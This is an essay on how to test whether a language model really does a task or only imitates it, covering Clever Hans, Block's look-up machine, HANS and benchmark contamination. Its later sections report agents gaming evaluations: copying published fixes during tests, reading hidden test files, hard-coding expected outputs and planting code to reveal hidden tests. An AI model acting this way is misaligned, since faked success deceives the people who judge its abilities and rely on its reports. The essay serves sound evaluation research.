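# Capability versus imitation in language models: how to test whether a system can do a task or only produces text that looks like doing it

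## What it means to do a task, and what imitation would look like

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it produces an answer one word or word-fragment at a time, and the answer is often right. A right answer alone doesn't show how the model produced it. The model may have worked the answer out, reproduced it from the text it learned from, or relied on a surface feature of the question that usually goes with that answer. Anyone who relies on a model for questions it has never been asked before needs to know which of these happened.

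A capability is something a system can reliably do over a stated range of inputs and under stated conditions. Imitation is output that resembles doing the task but comes from recall, a shortcut, or copying the style of good work. The problem of telling them apart is older than computers, and one of the best-documented early cases involved a horse.

### Clever Hans

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten was showing visitors in Berlin a horse named Hans that appeared to read, spell, count, add and name the weekday of a given date. Hans answered by tapping a forefoot. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported tests that varied only whether the questioner knew the answer. Hans correctly tapped the number on a card in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner had seen it, but in 8% of 49 tests when nobody present had. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst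 whispered another, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When the experimenters immediately repeated each test, this time knowing the sum, he got 29 of 31.

The arithmetic is the same in both conditions. A horse that could add would not need the questioner to know the answer, so the fall from 29 to 3 is very hard to reconcile with adding, though it does not yet explain how Hans got the 29.

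To find out, Pfungst fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he certainly could not. (Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence* wrongly gives the 6% as the score when von Osten did not know the answer.) An earlier attempt with smaller blinders shows how easily an imperfect control can mislead. In 39 of those 108 tests, nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round the edge, and he was right in 72% of these. Von Osten counted them as tests without sight, which would have put Hans's score without seeing anyone at about 53% and made the visual explanation look weak.

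Hans was watching for a slight upward jerk of the questioner's head, which people made without knowing it when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst then produced the cue on purpose. When he asked Hans to add 3 and 4 and kept still until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six tests of this kind gave similar results. This is better evidence than the low scores, because Pfungst could predict which wrong answer the horse would give.

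Hans did have a skill. He read movements so small that people who did not know about them never noticed them, however closely they looked. He was imitating arithmetic, but he was really reading movements. Similarly, a claim that a language model is imitating needs to specify which task it is imitating, because the model may really be doing a different one.

### Why language models raise the question

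Developers build a language model by adjusting its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of mostly human-written text. They add another stage for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate text before they answer. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes this stage as typically further training on selected examples of written-out reasoning, and reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check.

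Training a system to continue text does not determine the method it uses. The training text contains questions with their answers, and it contains the manner of people who know what they are talking about, so a system trained on it could sound right, and often be right, without doing the work. A program can predict what follows "23 + 34 =" by having seen that sum or by adding. But there are nearly 10^20 possible pairs of ten-digit numbers, far more than any collection of text could hold, so a program that predicts their sums well has to be computing something. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, make the general point that internal representations of more abstract structure help a system compress the surface statistics of a large body of text. Rewarding checkable answers does not determine the method either, because the training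 strengthens any shortcut that reaches the right final answer.

Thephrase "it only predicts the next word" fairly describes what the first stage of training rewards, but it is a poor guide to what the trained model does, which has to be determined by experiment.

### Kinds of imitation, and kinds of limited ability

Harding and Sharadin imagine a man called Kevin who sorts Ming vases from forgeries and gets nearly all of them right. He may have seen every one of these vases before, with its label, and remember the labels. This is recall, and it doesn't involve detecting forgeries. Or he may be separating vases in good condition from those in bad condition, in a collection where the damaged ones happen to be the forgeries. This is a shortcut, a rule that uses a surface feature and works only where that feature correlates with the right answer.

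Copied style differs from the other kinds of imitation because it need not produce right answers. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block describes a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to play a psychiatrist. It looked for ranked key words and returned a stock phrase, so a remark about a frightened father drew the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Spectators misread the horse Hans in a similar way. When the questioner's head moved a little late, Hans stopped his foot in mid-air, and they thought he had nearly made a mistake and corrected himself. A language model that copies style may write a proof with all the customary phrases and a false step in the middle. Checking against an answer key reveals this at once, but when there is no key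 and a reader has to judge the work, style is the most troublesome kind of imitation.

Real but limited ability is different from imitation. A pupil who knows how to carry digits but occasionally drops one is doing addition. Her errors are scattered, fall in different places when she repeats the sum, and are more frequent in longer sums. A pupil who has never learned what to do when a carry runs through several nines is also doing addition, but only over part of the domain. He gets that whole class of sums wrong and all the others right.

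It is sometimes hard to tell a partial procedure from a shortcut. In clear cases, a partial procedure uses what makes the answer right (the digits, the glaze), while a shortcut uses something that merely accompanies the right answer (the phrasing of the question, the chips in the rim). Harding and Sharadin accept that a heuristic that gave the right verdict on every vase would amount to an ability to detect forgeries. Anyone who calls a model's method a shortcut should therefore give an example, within the claimed range of cases, where the method gives the wrong answer.

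### Performance and competence

Recall and shortcuts inflate a system's test score, but a score can also understate what the system can do. Psychologists and linguists describe both cases using a distinction between performance and competence that goes back to Noam Chomsky's work of 1965. Performance is what a system does on a given test, and competence is the internal knowledge or procedure that the performance may or may not reveal. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of one student who passes by cheating, without knowing the material, and another who knows it but fails because of nerves.

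A language model can fail a test of an ability it has, much as a nervous person can. Millière and Rathkopf cite a 2024 experiment in which Hu and Frank tested whether models track grammatical agreement. They showed a model two sentences, "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and asked which was better English. They also compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences, and this often gave better results than asking. A model can assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence and still be bad at answering questions about grammar, so a tester who only asks will underrate it. Limits on computation can also hide an ability. A reasoning model may fail a problem with a small allowance of intermediate text and solve it with a larger one.

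Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply the distinction to language models almost entirely in one direction, readily explaining away successes but taking failures at face value. The complaint is reasonable, but the opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Anyone who wants to believe in a capability can blame every failure on some obstacle, and then no result can count against the claim. The obvious safeguard is to remove the supposed obstacle and run the test again, as Hu and Frank did when they dropped the question about grammar. If nobody can remove the obstacle, or if removing it changes nothing, the failure should count as evidence against the capability, though not as proof. Elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's best performance, consists largely of removing such obstacles and retesting systematically.

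A harder problem is deciding whether something is an obstacle to the task or part of it. Counting, for example, looks trivial to people but may not be for a model. Millière and Rathkopf propose that a failure shouldn't count against a system's ability when it comes from parts of the system other than those that produce its successes. This criterion is sensible, but a tester who sees only questions and answers cannot apply it.

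### The machine that looks everything up

In 1981 Block argued that no behavioural test could rule out imitation altogether, and his argument still shapes the discussion. He was criticising the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. He was also criticising the more general view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone types.

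Suppose the test lasts an hour. Only so many sentences can be typed in that time, so the set of possible conversations is enormous but finite. Imagine that a large team of programmers picks out every conversation in which one party's replies are sensible and records them all on tape. Block suggests using the replies his Aunt Bertha might give. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the next line. After the judge replies, the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on until the hour is up.

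This machine gives a sensible answer to whatever the judge types. According to Block, it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and all the intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, since the man and the machine both relay other people's thinking.

For any test of fixed length, however many or clever its questions, there is a possible look-up machine that passes it, because the tape covers every question that fits into the time. Good answers on a finite test therefore never logically prove that the system worked them out. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, rejects his conclusion and locates the machine's lack of intelligence in its linguistic behaviour instead of its inner processes. Most objections to Block, however, concern the size of the tape.

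Block raised this objection himself. He started from an estimate that there are 10^30 grammatical twenty-word English sentences, and supposed that 10^15 of them make sense. At a hundred sentences per hour, that gives 10^1500 possible hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. This did not trouble him, because he wanted to refute a claim about what intelligence is, and that only requires the machine to be logically possible.

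A tester does have to care about what can exist. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, gave up logical proof for overwhelming probability and worked out what a test then shows. His reasoning has two steps. Take the space of all possible conversations, and say that a system has the general capacity if it would respond sensibly in at least half of them. Draw $k$ conversations at random and pass the system if it does well in more than three quarters of the sample. The chance of passing a system that lacks the capacity is then below

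$$e^{-ck}, \qquad c = \frac{(1/2 - 3/4)^2}{2(1 - 1/2)} = \frac{1}{16}.$$

With 1,000 conversations, this probability is about one in 10^27. (For 300, Shieber gives one in 10^10. His formula yields about one in 10^8, but the argument still holds.) So a modest random sample supports a conclusion about the whole space.

A machine that memorizes its responses needs storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation if it is to cover a fixed share of all possible conversations. Shieber estimates the information capacity of the universe at about 10^120 bits and generously rounds it up to 10^200, whose base-2 logarithm is about 670. English carries roughly one bit per character, so a memory the size of the universe would run out at around 670 characters, or 140 words. Less than a minute of conversation would therefore expose a machine that relied purely on memory.

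I find no serious gap in this as a reply to the pure look-up machine, but it is much less reassuring about language models, for two reasons. First, Shieber draws his conversations at random from everything that anyone could say, while real testers draw their questions from textbooks, examinations and published collections. Those sources are a very small part of that space and the part most likely to be in a model's training text, so a system can easily store the questions on the test even though it can't store every possible question. Second, limits on storage do not rule out shortcuts, because a shortcut may take only a few lines to write down and still cover millions of questions. Block saw this too, and remarked that a machine which only had to do as well as most people might manage with a small stock of recorded conversations plus "a bag of tricks" like Weizenbaum's. The serious alternative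 to real capability in a language model is that mixture of some recall and some shortcuts.

### What would settle it

People who agree about all of this still disagree about what they are trying to establish. For Block, and for many philosophers since, whether a system is really doing a task depends on its inner process. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) asks whether a model's behaviour comes partly from processing internal representations or entirely from memorisation and "stochastic table look-up". He offers four conditions that together suffice for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour with regard to the feature, and the state is part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Yetman argues that at least some of what language models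 do meets this standard.

This view explains why we expect success to continue. Someone who knows that a program adds by a general method has a reason to trust it with numbers that nobody has tried. The view's weakness is that it can tempt people to demand the human method. Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic chauvinism, and answer that a general procedure for addition is competence at addition even if no person ever added that way. Block does not demand the human method either. He imagines Martians whose minds work quite unlike ours, and says it would be crude to deny them intelligence for that reason. He claims only that certain processes, such as looking up the whole conversation, do not qualify as intelligent, and he admits that he cannot say in general which ones do.

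Harding and Sharadin start from success across a range of conditions, but they add a further requirement because a system can succeed without its output being directed at the task. Roughly, a model has a capability if there is some set of background conditions (prompt, sampling method and so on) in which it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task. They propose testing whether an output is directed at the task by changing the question. The output should change when something relevant to the task changes, and stay the same when something irrelevant does. A model that answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?" should give a different answer when 23 becomes 24, and the same answer when "what is" becomes "what is the sum of". If the prompt begins with an instruction to output 57 whatever comes next, the model still answers the original question correctly, but it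 fails the test because changing 23 to 24 makes no difference.

This account is the most usable of the three for someone running an evaluation, and it requires them to state the range of conditions in which they claim a model has a capability. Harding and Sharadin accept that a model which only repeats stored answers has a capability of a kind in a setting where no new questions come up, but lacks the general one. They also set out the account's limits. Behaviour alone cannot distinguish two processes that give the same outputs in every condition. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, so the half of the test that relies on irrelevant changes is unavailable. The procedure also discards outputs not directed at the task, so a model that attempts only a few of the questions may look reliable on very little evidence.

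Some think the contrast between capability and imitation is too sharp. Critics sometimes call language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they stitch together likely sequences of words. Harding and Sharadin grant that there is no clean line between parrots and capable systems, because modelling the statistics of enough text well favours some grasp of structure. One system may also contain several methods at once. Millière and Rathkopf cite work on a small network that had learned a general method for modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) but did worse on new sums until the answers it had memorised earlier faded.

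I think capability is a matter of degree, but that description needs to specify what there is more or less of. A Kevin who remembers 80% of the vases and a Kevin who can judge 80% of vases by the glaze get the same mark, but they will do very differently with the next shipment. The degrees that matter are how wide a range of cases the system succeeds on and how reliably it succeeds within that range. Once these are specified, the positions lead to the same conclusions about most experiments. They differ on a system that succeeds on every case anyone has tried, by a method that looks like storage. Someone who cares about inner process would deny that it has the capability, while someone who cares about range would want to know where the storage ends. For practical purposes, the claim to test is about range, and evidence about the inner process is useful for estimating how far beyond the tested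 cases the success is likely to extend.

### Naming the shortcut first

"Maybe it is only pattern matching" is not yet a hypothesis, because it is compatible with any result. Pfungst's suspicion became testable when he could state the horse's rule, which was to start tapping when the questioner bent forward and stop when the questioner's head jerked up. Such a rule predicts an answer to every question, so a tester can create questions for which the predicted answer differs from the correct one.

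The standard example from language research is HANS, a dataset that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published in 2019. It tests natural language inference, in which a system reads a premise and a conclusion and decides whether the conclusion follows. BERT, an early language model from Google, scored highly on the usual tests of this task. McCoy and his colleagues suspected that it was relying on three simple rules based on sentence structure. One was to accept any conclusion that shares enough words with the premise. This rule does well on ordinary test sets because a conclusion that follows usually repeats the premise's words.

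To take an invented example, "The lawyer thanked the judge" does not imply "The judge thanked the lawyer." Both sentences contain the same words, so a system that uses the overlap rule accepts the inference, while a system that follows who did what to whom rejects it. HANS consists of sentence pairs built to test whether a system uses the suspected rules. As Harding and Sharadin recount, BERT's performance fell on the examples where the rules give the wrong answer, and McCoy and his colleagues concluded that in many cases the model had been right for the wrong reason.

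The same steps work for any suspected shortcut. The tester writes down the rule in enough detail that somebody could follow it without understanding the task. The tester then collects questions on which the rule gives a wrong answer, and matches them with equally long and equally hard questions on which it gives the right one. Without the matched set, a low score might only mean that the new questions are harder. Such a second difference between two conditions, which could itself explain the result, is called a confound. Before running the model, the tester records the rule's answer to each question, and afterward examines the model's wrong answers as well as its score. Errors that match the rule's answers support the suspicion. If the errors are scattered, the model is probably using some other method, and using it badly.

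Even a carefully built test of this kind can only check for the rules its designers thought of. HANS tested for three, and a model that avoids all of them may depend on a fourth. The result also can't be applied to current models, which are very different systems from BERT, although the design of the test has lasted.

A tester who has no particular shortcut in mind can still change a familiar question in four general ways and compare the results with the patterns in the table. The table assumes that the changed question is about as hard as the original, except when the change is in length. It has no row for copied style, because a model can write in the style of good work under all four changes whether or not its answer is right. A person may add perfectly in base 10 without ever having learned to add in base 9, so failure under changed rules is evidence against a claim to understand addition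 in general, but much weaker evidence against a claim to be able to add.

| How the model gets its answers | New details (other numbers or names) | New rules | New wording, same meaning | Greater length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Score drops; wrong answers are often the answers to the original question | Answers still fit the old rules | Light rewording does little harm; heavy rewording breaks the match with the stored text | Fails on anything longer than the stored examples |
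| Shortcut | Answers follow the cue, and go wrong in a predictable direction where the cue misleads | Right only where the cue happens to agree with the new rules | Answers shift when the rewording adds or removes the cue | Little change if the cue survives; otherwise a drop that has little to do with the number of steps |
| Partial procedure | Holds inside the part it covers; fails on whole classes of question outside it | Holds only for rules that the procedure happens to cover | Mostly holds | Holds up to some limit, then drops steeply |
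| Full procedure, with occasional slips | Holds, and the answer changes as it should | Holds if the procedure can take the rule as an input; otherwise fails | Holds | Declines gradually, since each added step is one more chance to slip |

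## Ruling out answers that were remembered or looked up

Testers usually try to rule out recall first. A model can recall or look up an answer only if it has had access to the test material. The training data may have included the test questions or close copies of them, a problem researchers call contamination. A model that can browse the web or open files may also find the answers during the test.

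A model that had access to the answers might have scored as well without them, so evidence of access is not enough to show that it produced the score.

### Searching the training data

When the training data is open, a tester can search it for the questions. The usual method is to split each question into n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) and flag the question if too many of them also appear in the training text. Some overlap is unavoidable because stock phrases appear in many texts. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for methods that guess whether a model has seen a given text, sets a strict limit of 20% overlap in 13-grams, and the texts that pass still overlap by 5.31% on average.

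Checking directly whether a model saw the answers in training requires access to its training data. *Test of Time* (2025) points out that most developers of frontier models do not publish this data, including some who release the finished model for anyone to run.

Even with access to the training data, a search for matching text misses questions that someone has reworded. GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021, contains one that begins "James writes a 3-page letter to 2 different friends twice a week." The answer is the number of pages he writes in a year. "Every Monday and Thursday, two of James's friends each get three pages from him" sets up the same problem, but a filter that looks for shared runs of thirteen words would not match the two. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), a taxonomy of the ways tests leak, cites a 2023 experiment in which Yang and colleagues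 trained a fairly small model, with 13 billion parameters, on reworded test items that n-gram filters fail to catch. Its scores rose to the level of GPT-4.

A German research consortium did something similar by accident. In July 2026 it released Soofi S, an open model for German and English, whose training data included paraphrased practice questions from 25 standard tests. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, disclosed that the data also included paraphrases of the actual test questions in GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, in English and in machine-translated German. GPQA has no practice questions, but the hosting site labels all of its questions "train" by default, and the consortium's software relied on that label.

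The developers tracked the model's scores throughout training and noticed nothing wrong. On GPQA-Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, the model's score climbed gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, or about 22 more correct answers. It did not jump when the contaminated data was added, and other scores were rising just as fast, including an 18.3-point gain on the programming test HumanEval. We don't know how much of the GPQA gain came from recall, and finding out would probably take a second training run without those questions. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) originally credited the German data recipe for a 9.6-point lead on GPQA-Diamond over a model of identical design. The consortium has since dropped GPQA from its results.

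People outside the project found the leak by reading the published data, which is a good argument for publishing it. The consortium now checks each source against a list of actual training material, which addresses the cause. It has also started screening its training data for n-gram overlap with its tests, but this would be much less effective at catching paraphrases and translations like the ones that got through.

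### Asking the model to continue the question

If the training data is closed, the tester has to look for traces of the test questions in the model. The simplest way is to give the model the opening of a question and ask for the rest word for word. A long exact continuation, with the right arbitrary names and numbers, is very hard to produce without having seen the text. Failure to continue is much weaker evidence that the model hasn't seen the text, because a model can learn from a text it cannot recite. *Benchmark Contamination* therefore treats a closed model's exposure as often unknown, since probing from outside cannot show that a question was absent from the training data.

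OpenAI used a more persistent version of this check on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks built from real bugs in twelve public Python projects. The model gets a bug report and the code as it stood before the fix, and its change must pass tests that it can't see. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5 questioned OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, tests and original human-written fix. Over fifteen turns, it could vary its prompts and supply the first words of the other model's reply. A judge model rated how much task-specific detail the replies contained. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given away too much of the answer.

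OpenAI concluded that all three models had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training. Its published examples are not equally convincing, however:

- Gemini 3 Flash received nothing but a task's ID and returned the substance of the bug report, the corrected pattern for valid usernames and the exact line numbers of the change. It is difficult to see how it could have done this without having seen the fix.
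- GPT-5.2 received an ID and part of the description, and produced the new condition that the fix adds. OpenAI calls this the exact fix, but the model put the condition a few lines too early, before the program looks for the username under other field names. Its version would turn away some valid logins.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted four lines of code and the comment above them word for word. But the fix consisted of deleting those lines. They were already in the public project, and a model taking the test would have them in front of it, so the quotation shows that Opus had memorised part of the project and not necessarily that it remembered the fix.

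OpenAI does not report how many tasks each model could recall, so the audit shows exposure but not how much that exposure raised any model's score.

The audit also found that some of the benchmark's tests reject correct fixes. OpenAI had experienced software engineers, at least six per task, review 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious defects in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix doesn't need. For example, one test imports a function named `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description had left out.

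Such tests make an able model look worse than it is. Contamination inflates scores even on these tests, because a model that has seen the original fix can supply the unstated name. OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model wrote in its chain of thought that this parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" of the software. This could be a memory of the public release notes, which an experienced developer might also have, but it still isn't the skill that the task was meant to test. About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are defective. Scoring much above 84% would therefore require passing tasks that OpenAI considers extremely difficult or impossible to pass fairly. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

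### Measuring how familiar a text is

A model may also show familiarity with a text that it can't recite. Since it assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it, a tester who can see these probabilities can calculate an average for a whole question:

$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th token and $c$ is the number of characters. A higher value means that the model finds the text less surprising. Methods that use such signals to decide whether a text was in the training data go by the name of membership inference.

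Low surprise is hard to use as evidence that a model saw a text in training, because the text may just be plain. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) reports that results for single examples are noisy in large models, and *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) reports that small changes of wording can alter the verdict. Some researchers pool the weak signals from a whole test and compare them with those from similar questions that the model cannot have seen. This is statistically much better, but it requires a set of such questions.

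### Comparing scores before and after the training cutoff

Testers can easily find questions a model has not seen by using ones written after its training cutoff, the date after which its developer collected no more training text. A markedly lower score on these than on older questions suggests that the model had memorised some of the older ones.

Whether a model could retrieve an answer instead of working it out depends on when the answer became available. *Benchmark Contamination* gives the example of asking a model to predict which gene causes a disease from evidence that predates the discovery. If the discovery came before the model's cutoff, the model can retrieve the answer, even if someone wrote the question yesterday.

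Old and new questions also differ in content, style and difficulty. *OLMo-Detect* warns that vocabulary, topics and style drift over time, and that methods which seem good at separating seen from unseen text may only be detecting this drift. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school pupils, has thirty problems a year. Testers have often compared a model's results on the 2024 and 2025 problems, but the organisers do not promise that the problems will be equally hard each year.

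Suppose a model solves 27 of the 30 problems from 2024 and 23 of the 30 from 2025. Contamination could explain this drop of 13 percentage points, but so could luck in the choice of problems, even if the two years were equally hard. The standard error of the difference between two sets this small is about 9.5 points, so a drop of this size could easily occur by chance. Equal scores wouldn't rule out contamination, because an easier second year could hide the effect of some recall in the first.

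A tester can check whether the 2025 problems are harder by giving both years' problems to a model of similar strength whose training ended before either examination. If that model's score drops by the same amount, the 2025 problems are probably harder and the drop is not evidence of recall. If only the suspected model's score drops, the case for contamination is much stronger. The comparison also works only if the later problems are new to the suspected model. The 2025 problems were new to models trained in 2024, but a model trained in 2026 may well have seen both years' problems with worked solutions.

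### Writing a fresh parallel test

The remaining option is to write new questions as much like the old ones as possible. The best-known example is *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024), which introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems commissioned to match GSM8K. The models it tested are old, so it is now mainly of historical interest, but the method is still worth copying.

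Zhang and colleagues used only human writers, because a language model might have reproduced something it had read. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to write a new one that took a specified number of steps. They wrote 2,108 problems. A second person then solved each one without seeing the intended answer, and problems were discarded if the two answers differed. A further quality check left 1,375. Language models do worse with large numbers, so the researchers then removed problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K as closely as possible.

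Three checks compared the new problem set, GSM1k, with GSM8K. Nineteen people tried to pick out the one new problem from groups of five, and succeeded 21.83% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Fourteen others solved as many problems as they could in fifteen minutes, and averaged 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k, so the new set was if anything slightly easier. Two models trained only on data from before 2021, when GSM8K did not yet exist, also did about equally well on both sets. This last check is the least informative, because both models were so weak at arithmetic that any gap would have been small.

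The largest fall in score from GSM8K to the new problems was 8 percentage points in the final version of the paper. The often-quoted figure of 13 comes from the May 2024 preprint. With about 1,200 problems in each set, the standard error of a difference is around 1.6 points, so chance does not explain a fall of 8. The Phi and Mistral families did better on GSM8K than on the new problems in nearly every version and size. Frontier models such as GPT-4, Gemini and Claude showed little or no fall, and some Claude models did slightly better on the new problems.

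Zhang and colleagues also used the formula above to calculate the probability each model assigned to the GSM8K test questions. Models that assigned them higher probability tended to have larger falls in accuracy on GSM1k, though the rank correlation was a modest 0.36. (The abstract prints this figure as a squared correlation, which would mean a stronger link.) Math-Shepherd, a version of Mistral trained further on mathematical reasoning, had one of the largest falls but assigned the questions fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that scored individual steps of reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this passed on information about GSM8K solutions without the questions themselves. The Llemma models assigned the test questions very high probability, and their open training data contained a few GSM8K problems, yet they did almost as well on GSM1k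 as on GSM8K.

A lower score on a fresh test doesn't prove that the original questions were in the training data. The score can also drop because the developer trained the model on many similar problems or chose among versions of it by their GSM8K scores.

A model can score lower on new problems and still be doing more than remembering. Phi-2's score fell by 6% between the two tests, but it still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters. Phi-2 can't have recalled those answers, because nobody had published the questions. The frontier models may well have seen GSM8K too. Zhang and colleagues note that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap between its scores, and they doubt that the company had protected only that model from contamination. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to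 solve such problems whether or not it has seen the test. Their argument is persuasive, although it rests on a single family of models.

*Benchmark Contamination* describes cases in which a question is new but follows a familiar template, so no search for overlapping text could find a leak. GSM1k has this limitation because its writers deliberately imitated GSM8K. It can rule out stored answers, but it is weak evidence of whether a model could handle a different kind of problem. The next section covers studies that examined this using variants of GSM8K generated from templates.

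New tests also become less useful once their questions could be in a model's training data. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private and promised to release it by June 2025, or sooner if leading open models reached 95% on it. That deadline has passed, so a new model may have seen the problems. The same is true of any reworded or altered test that its makers put online. Keeping a test private delays this, but outsiders then can't check the questions for mistakes, and testing a closed model still requires sending the questions to a company's servers.

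### Looking up the answer during the test

All these checks concern what the model saw in training. But many current tests let the model work as an agent that runs commands, reads files and sometimes searches the web. An agent can find a published solution during the test, even if that solution was not in its training data.

OpenAI found that models remembered much less of SWE-bench Pro than of SWE-bench Verified, and recommended it as a replacement. But SWE-bench Pro also uses public software projects whose bugs have already been fixed, so a model may be able to look up the fix. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain had an auditing model read 731 SWE-bench Pro attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, without telling the auditor which had passed. In 57% of the attempts, Opus had found the fix on the web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%,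 it had searched the project's version history, which the test's makers had left in place, for the later change that fixed the bug. Of the successful attempts, 63% had retrieved the fix.

Jain then used a stricter harness that deleted the version history before the agent started and blocked the internet, except for a list of sites for downloading software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Both restrictions applied at once, so the drop can't be attributed to losing the internet alone.

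If Opus could not have solved any of the problems it looked up, its score would have dropped to about 32%. It dropped only to 73%, which suggests that Opus could solve roughly three quarters of them without the published fix. This estimate is rough because the auditing model will have made some mistakes, results vary between runs, and blocking the web also removes ordinary documentation. Even so, a fair score for Opus would be lower than the original but well above the 32% it would get if every retrieved answer counted as a failure.

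Lookup can distort comparisons between models even more than it distorts any single score. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related test, Opus 4.8 led the older Opus 4.6 by about 15 points in the ordinary harness but by only 6 in the strict one, both at their highest effort setting. More than half of the apparent progress therefore disappeared under the stricter harness. The figures come from Jain's company, Cursor, which sells a coding tool, trains a competing model and promotes a private benchmark. These interests could bias the results, but Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest fall in the study, from 74.7% to 54.0% on SWE-bench Pro. Jain also says the size of the gap between harnesses depends on the prompt, and that agents looked for known fixes more often when told to keep working without stopping.

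A programmer who finds an existing fix for a bug online has usually done the job well, so an agent that searches the web isn't necessarily cheating. Whether the search counts against the agent depends on the capability being claimed. Finding an existing fix is no evidence that the agent can repair bugs nobody has repaired before.

### Satisfying the scorer

An agent can also score well without producing or finding a solution. Automatic scoring checks for a sign of success, such as passing tests, and the agent may be able to create that sign directly. In one of Jain's examples, an agent obtained the hidden test files and hard-coded the expected error message into its program. Researchers call this reward hacking, and many, including Jain, also use the term for looking up the answer.

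In June 2026, cheating made the estimated time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost impossible to interpret. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On its software tasks, METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same harness. It counted as cheating any exploitation of bugs in the test environment and any strategy that the task disallowed. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that stated the expected answer.

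The time horizon depends enormously on what one does with those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Counting them as either failures or successes assumes an answer to whether the model could have done those tasks honestly. Leaving them out isn't neutral either, because it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that affect the estimate most. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, but it based this on the general trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says this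 did not change its conclusions.

The standard figure of 11.3 hours is the safest of the three to quote as something the model demonstrated, but it isn't an upper limit. Better statistics can't narrow the range much, because the attempts that would settle it, ones that don't exploit loopholes, are missing. Getting them requires closing the loopholes and giving the model the same tasks again, as Jain did with the bug fixes, then checking the new attempts for loopholes that the first round missed.

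## Changing the details while keeping the method the same

Writing fresh questions by hand, as was done for GSM1k, takes a lot of work. It is easier to change the names and numbers in an existing question while keeping the method of solving it the same, which can produce hundreds of variants from one question. A model that can work out the original should also work out the variants, while a model that only remembers the original's answer should get them wrong. However, the variants can easily turn out harder than the originals, and the difference in scores is often too small to distinguish from luck.

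### Turning one problem into a template

The GSM8K problem about James's letters (3 pages each to 2 friends, twice a week) is short enough to show the whole procedure. The tester first replaces the name and the three numbers with variables:

> [Name] writes a [p]-page letter to [f] different friends [t] times a week. How many pages does [Name] write in a year?

A year has 52 weeks, so the answer is

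$$A = 52 \times p \times f \times t.$$

As a check on the formula, the original values give 52 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 624, the correct answer to the original problem.

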